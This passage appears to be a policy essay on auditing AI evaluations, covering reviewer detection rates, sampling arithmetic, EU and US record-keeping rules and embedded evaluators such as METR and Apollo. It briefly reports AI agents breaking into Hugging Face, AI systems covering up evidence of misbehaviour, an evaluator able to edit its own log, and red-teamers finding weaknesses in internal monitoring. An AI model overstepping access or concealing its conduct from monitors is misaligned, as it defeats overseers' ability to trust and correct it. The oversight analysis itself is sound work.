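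Restricting the changes reviewers could make worked better. Software accepted a change only if the reviewer's record correctly showed that the proposal broke the limit and that the replacement did not. All 96 correct proposals then stayed unchanged, and reviewers replaced as many limit-breaking proposals with the best policy as before. But the restriction also blocks every improvement to a proposal that breaks no limit, and it prevented many such improvements in a second task, on choosing public projects.

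A regulator could sort objections to an evaluation in the same way. If an AI reviewer objects that the evaluator counted 60 timeouts as approvals, software can check the objection against the log. Software can't check an objection that the applicants' incomes are too high for a useful test, so a person has to decide.

### How many transcripts to read

Few reviewers can read every transcript, so it matters how likely a sample is to reveal a problem. Suppose that 5% of the transcripts hide an omission and that a reviewer catches 39.4% of those they read, as the crowdworkers did. Each transcript then has a 0.05 × 0.394 = 1.97% chance of producing a find, and the chance of at least one find in n transcripts is

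1 − (1 − 0.0197)ⁿ

A reviewer who reads five transcripts has a 9.5% chance of finding an error, and would need to read 116 to have a 90% chance. A reviewer who never missed an error would have a 22.6% chance after five transcripts and would need to read 45 to reach 90%.

Planning documents can easily assume, without saying so, that reviewers catch every failure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) includes a table of how many audits a company needs to detect at least one failure. At a 5% failure rate, the table lists 14 audits for a 50% chance, 45 for a 90% chance and 90 for a 99% chance. These numbers are right only if an audit never misses a failure. If auditors detected failures at the same rate as the crowdworkers, the company would need 35, 116 and 232 audits.

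For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two professional annotators each checked the full records of 20 research tasks carried out by AI agents, with about 155 actions and 286 claims per record. One pass through all 20 took 25 to 50 hours, or 1.25 to 2.5 hours per record. At that speed, checking 116 records would take 145 to 290 hours. Annotators who check every claim would probably catch more than 39.4% of omissions and so need fewer records, but even a reader who caught every omission would need 45, which would take 56 to 113 hours.

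The reviewer also has to deal with false alarms. Of 1,000 transcripts, 50 would hide an omission. Readers like the crowdworkers would flag about 20 of those 50 and, with a false-alarm rate of 15.5%, about 147 of the other 950. Only about 12% of the flagged transcripts would contain an omission. The next table repeats the calculation for the three prompts that Park and colleagues tried on AI reviewers, again assuming omissions in 5% of transcripts.

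| Reviewer | Omissions caught | False alarms | Transcripts for a 90% chance of a find | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 39.4% | 15.5% | 116 | 12% |
| AI, general prompt | 31% | 20% | 148 | 8% |
| AI, prompt listing the kinds of error | 79% | 20% | 58 | 17% |
| AI, prompt about omissions only | 90% | 50% | 51 | 9% |

The number in the fourth column hardly matters for an AI reviewer, which can read every transcript. But a person has to check its flags, so the last column still matters. With the omissions-only prompt, the AI reviewer would flag 520 of the 1,000 transcripts, and checking those would be over half the work of reading them all.

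On some tasks, false-alarm rates can be much lower, so that most flags are correct even when faults are rare. In *ReproBridge* (2026), two AI auditors judged whether task outcomes from eight machine-learning papers were valid, and two people checked 818 of the outcomes. The people found 39 invalid ones, or 4.8%, close to the 5% in the example. The auditor Codex caught 79.5% of these, and 88.6% of its flags were correct. The auditor Claude caught 61.5%, and 85.7% of its flags were correct. That works out to only about four false alarms per auditor among the 779 valid outcomes. Many outcomes came from the same paper and could share evidence, so the results may not hold for other papers.

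Having two people read every transcript is less efficient than having one person read more transcripts. If the two readers' misses were unrelated, at least one of them would catch 63% of omissions, and they would need 72 transcripts for a 90% chance of finding at least one. That is 144 readings, compared with 116 for a single reader. The readers probably tend to miss the same omissions, which makes double reading even less efficient. The second reader could instead check the first one's flags. If a flag counted only when both readers raised it independently, about 25% of counted flags would be real, but the pair would catch only about 16% of omissions.

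All these calculations assume that the reviewer draws transcripts at random from a large set, and that the outcome for one transcript doesn't affect the chances for the next. Both assumptions can fail. If the omissions all occur late in a run, a reviewer who reads the first 116 transcripts will find none. If the omissions are all of a kind the reviewer doesn't recognise, reading more transcripts won't help.

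### Measuring a regulator's own reviewers

The 39.4% comes from crowdworkers who each answered a yes-or-no question about a single moral judgment. A regulator's staff would know the subject, have more time and be responsible for the result, so they might do much better. But real transcripts are far longer, and a reviewer may have to read dozens in a row, so they might also do worse. Studies with industry professionals are small. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) included four practitioners in its second study, two of them compliance leads.

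A regulator could measure its reviewers' detection rate by planting errors. Someone outside the review team would remove an important step from each of 100 transcripts and mix them with unaltered ones, so that the test also measures false alarms. If the reviewers found 39 of the 100 omissions, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would run from about 30% to 49%. If 5% of real transcripts had omissions, the reviewers would then need to read roughly 90 to 150 transcripts for a 90% chance of finding at least one omission.

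## What laws and audit standards ask for now

Reviewers can read 100 transcripts only if someone has kept them and must hand them over, and few laws clearly require either. Most require a description of the tests and their results. For the loan test, that description could give the refusal rates for both districts without including any applications or letters.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the loan model would fall under its stricter rules if the lender operated in the EU. Before the system goes into use, its provider (the lender, if it built the system) must draw up technical documentation, which it must then keep for ten years. Under Annex IV, the documentation must include the testing procedures, the test data, the measures of accuracy and possible discrimination, and "test logs and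 all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons".

This comes closer to an audit trail than most of the other texts, but the Annex doesn't define a test log. The lender could file all 2,000 applications and letters, or a page of totals, and call either one a log. A signature identifies who is responsible for a report, but it doesn't prove when the file was made, which an outside timestamp would do. The Annex also doesn't require a plan fixed before the run or a list of abandoned runs.

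The Act also uses "logs" to mean the records of events that Article 12 requires a high-risk system to make automatically while it is in use. Companies must keep these logs for at least six months. The lender's logs would cover real customers, not the invented pairs. If they record the system's version, they could help a reviewer check that the version in use is the one that passed the test. But a customer who complains after eight months may find that the lender has deleted them, unless banking rules require it to keep them longer.

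None of this binds the lender yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that amendments in force since July postponed the high-risk rules. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### General-purpose models and the five samples

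Different rules apply to the company that developed the underlying language model. If the model is general-purpose and poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which broadly means it is among the most capable, Annex XI requires the developer to describe the evaluation strategies and results in detail. The European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter assigns this part of Annex XI to Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter.

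The safety chapter, in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), goes further than the Annex. Signatories must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report by the time they release a model, although the Office may allow a short delay. The report must contain:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks
- the tasks, how the developer ran and scored them, and how it drew out the model's abilities
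- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- any other run that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like. In the loan test, they might show that all the applicants are implausibly rich. But five samples are of little use for finding rare errors. If 5% of transcripts contain an omission, a reviewer who reads five has at best a 23% chance of finding one. Even if a perfect reviewer found no faults in five samples, the fault rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

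More importantly, the AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples. But the developer draws the samples itself, and the reporting rules don't require it to show how. If the developer supplied a numbered list of all runs, the Office could choose which runs to sample.

The record-keeping rules are also weaker than they look. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for ten years after release, but that rule doesn't mention the raw inputs and outputs. A developer that deleted these after a year would still have its descriptions but couldn't supply more samples. Signatories must also track their key decisions, but they may leave the information in different places and compile it when the Office asks. Ojewale and colleagues complained about this kind of scattering. A file compiled after the request may be complete, but it can't prove that nobody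 changed the records beforehand.

The Code contains little about AI evaluators. A Model Report must describe how the model has been used, including to evaluate other models, so if a developer tests model B with model A, the report on A should include that use. The report on B must explain how the developer ran and scored the tests, but the reporting measures don't specifically require it to include an AI judge's instructions or error rates.

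If the documents are inadequate, Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand the documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either when the documents aren't enough to judge compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. They can get access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Regulators could use these powers to obtain a complete run log, but only if the developer still has one.

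### American states and the White House accord

Illinois has gone furthest of the American states on audits. Its SB 315 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to have an independent audit every year, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that commented on several of the bills. SB 315 also sets rules on access and on keeping and publishing the audit results. Each developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers write these frameworks themselves, so an audit that checks whether a developer follows its framework is easy to pass if the framework is vague.

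California passed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verifiers. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. According to the Transparency Coalition, the SB 813 standards had not been set as of late October 2026, so California had decided who may conduct an audit before deciding what it must contain. Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in 2027.

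The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. Later amendments replaced much of the text with provisions modelled on California's SB 53, a 2025 law that relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports rather than outside audits. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The earlier record-keeping duty was unusually clear and is still a useful model for other legislators, because developers who must make their tests repeatable have to record the settings and test items as well as the scores.

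At the federal level there is only a promise. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that this kind of oversight is voluntary and leaves companies considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled. A company could therefore keep its pledge whether its auditor reads every transcript or only the final report.

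### What auditors mean by enough evidence

ISAE 3000, accountants' general standard for checking claims other than past financial accounts, requires "sufficient appropriate evidence". "Sufficient" refers to the quantity of evidence and "appropriate" to its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. Under the standard, more evidence may not make up for poor evidence, as the extra citations in Yoo's policy reports illustrate.

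Evidence usually counts as more reliable when the auditor obtains it directly or from an independent source. By that rule, a call count from the company serving the model is better evidence than the evaluator's statement that it ran the test once. The auditor's working papers must allow an experienced outsider to understand the procedures, the results and the main judgements.

The standard offers two levels of assurance, and readers can easily miss the difference. With reasonable assurance, the auditor states a positive conclusion, for example that the lender reported its test results correctly. With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. This second statement is of little use to a reader who doesn't know how much the auditor checked.

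ISAE 3000 also requires suitable criteria for judging the claim, and these are often missing for AI. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is still hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. An audit firm could therefore collect strong evidence that the lender carried out a test, even if the test was badly chosen.

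Guidance written for AI evaluations, including NIST's draft on automated benchmarks and the International Network's guidance, is more specific but voluntary. STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025, covers tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers to explain why the test is relevant to the threat, give an example question, describe the prompting and scoring, and report the uncertainty in the results. If an AI judge did the scoring, they should name the model and describe how they checked its grades. A reader of such a report could see whether anyone had validated the judge, but would still need the underlying record to find the outputs it mislabelled.

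### A precedent for complete but weak reports

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. For each legal duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The first reports appeared in late 2024, and several auditors followed the assurance standard ISAE 3000.

These reports were long and mostly complete in form. Critics complained that auditors often checked whether a platform had a procedure without testing how well it worked, and that they relied heavily on the platform's own benchmarks. The rules partly encourage this reliance by requiring the platform to supply the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. Some reports gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Platforms can also remove confidential material from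 the published version, which makes it harder for outsiders to check an auditor's opinion.

A similar audit of the lender might confirm that it has a fair-lending policy, runs a paired test every year and files the results. All of this could be true even if the evaluator had counted 60 timeouts as approvals. An auditor who had to recalculate the refusal rates from the letters would be much more likely to notice the error.

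An audit can also fail because the law covers too little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The paper warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

### METR's proposals for access to internal transcripts

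METR has proposed giving outsiders access to much more of the record. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it said independent investigators of such incidents should be able to run all the models involved, see complete transcripts or test environments, and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

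It published a second proposal on 14 October, about assessments inside AI companies. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR wants developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose any redactions and limits on access.

Internal transcripts matter because tests on a finished model come too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI models for deception and is becoming an embedded evaluator, which works inside the developer, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But a test of the final version can't show how an earlier version behaved while the company was using it internally.

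Developers have since agreed to various terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes an older arrangement under which METR saw only Anthropic's internal report. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms OpenAI agreed to with four assessors in November.

| Assessment | What the assessor can see | Control over publication |
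|---|---|---|
| METR's review of a section of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings on risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question |
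| Apollo's embedded team at OpenAI | In the first stage, selected models, relevant training data, evaluation results and monitoring records, and researchers who can give context | OpenAI can ask for redactions, including of evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

METR will also examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). METR's access includes samples of training and evaluation transcripts. Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI assessments but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

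The redaction terms matter most, because readers have to trust the assessor if a company removes the evidence but leaves the conclusion. Apollo is at least allowed to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to attest. The scope statement by Jurkovic and colleagues is a good model for any audit report. It discloses in two short paragraphs that the review was fairly lightweight, that it drew on a single document, and that Anthropic could have blocked it.

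How often assessors report also affects how useful their work is. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. When outside evaluators monitor a model after release, the EU's code doesn't allow a signatory's disclosure procedure to delay their findings by more than 30 business days, except in exceptional circumstances.

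### Where traces and attributions appear

Of the laws, codes and standards described here, the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* gives reasoning traces the most attention. Developers must give outside evaluators who monitor a released model its traces where available, including those from the version with the fewest safety measures. The code also suggests that developers tell the AI Office if the traces become harder for people to read. But it does not state whether the five samples must include traces, and a developer could take "outputs" to mean only the final replies. That would leave out a good deal of evidence, because *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found that models often acknowledge an influential hint in the trace but not in the reply.

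The AI Act does not mention reasoning traces or feature attributions. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret its output, and refers to the "interpretation tools and methods available". Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the main elements of certain decisions that affect them. The lender might offer an attribution or a passage from a trace as that explanation, but the Act sets no test of whether either is faithful. ISAE 3000, which was written for all kinds of assurance work, does not mention traces or attributions, and neither does the Transparency Coalition's account of the state laws.

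### Secrets, personal data and dangerous content

The most common objection to handing over traces is that they reveal trade secrets. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes over redactions. METR (2026) treats hidden reasoning traces as sensitive data in its own security rules, but ranks details of architecture and training as more sensitive.

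But secrecy justifies limiting who reads a trace, not deleting it. Under the EU's code, the AI Office gets an unredacted Model Report unless national security law requires redactions, while the public gets a summary without sensitive commercial information. Anthropic makes a similar argument for giving evaluators deep access to information it can't publish, and is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. The third adds access similar to an employee's. Access can also vary within an evaluator's own organisation. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that METR researchers can open transcripts only from models they have permission to see.

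Evaluators also need secrecy, because a test loses its value if the developer trains a model on the questions. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) includes one developer's terms, under which the developer neither logs nor keeps the evaluators' inputs and outputs. This protects the test but leaves the evaluator with the only copy of the record, so a reviewer could no longer compare the two sides' transcripts. The developer might still have a count of the calls, because the same terms cap the evaluators' requests and a cap can't be enforced without counting them.

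Personal data is a smaller problem when the test cases are invented, as in the loan test. It becomes serious if the lender replays real applications, because the traces will then include details of real people's debts and jobs. Even METR's embedded team can't see Anthropic's customer data. A regulator could accept invented cases for the full record and inspect a few real ones on the lender's premises.

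Some transcripts are dangerous in themselves, for example if a model has explained how to make a pathogen more harmful. Sending copies to several reviewers creates more places where someone could steal them. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of the evaluator's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The developer could instead keep dangerous transcripts and let cleared reviewers read them on site. A hash filed with the regulator on the day of the run would let the reviewers check that they were reading the original.

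### Cost, pressure to please and too few readers

Cost is a good argument against requiring an attribution for every case, but a poor one against keeping traces. Once the model has written a trace, the only extra cost is storing it. Ten thousand transcripts of 50,000 tokens each come to 500 million tokens, or about 2 gigabytes of plain text, which fits on a phone. An attribution requires new calculations. At the 440 calls per loan in the study by AlMarri and colleagues, explaining 2,000 loans would take 880,000 calls, compared with 2,000 for the loan test itself.

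A harder objection is that companies will produce records to please the regulator. If a regulator rewards traces that look careful, developers have a reason to train models to write them, whether or not they are faithful. A checklist would make this worse, since Nitarach and colleagues found that traces behind wrong verdicts can pass one. A regulator can reduce the pressure by checking traces against the log and the data instead of grading their style. It can also bar developers from training on its tests. The EU's code already has a similar rule, which bars signatories from training models on the inputs or outputs of outside evaluators' tests without permission.

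An AI system might also tamper with the record. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools the way they protect critical security systems. An evaluator that could edit its own log would defeat every check that depends on that log.

Finally, regulators may not have enough people to read what they collect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. At the speed of the annotators in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, six people reading for 30 hours a week would finish 72 to 144 records a week, while a single series of tests can produce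 thousands.

Small teams can still achieve a lot on a narrow question. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks. They were looking for ways past a defence rather than reading an evaluation record, so their success doesn't show that two people could audit such a record.

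The usual response to a shortage of staff is inspection on request, where developers keep all their records and the regulator reads only those it asks for. This takes little of the regulator's staff time, and developers have a reason to keep the records of every run in order because they don't know which ones they will have to produce. But they have that reason only if the regulator does make requests, and if it may want to rerun a test, it has to make them before the provider retires the model.
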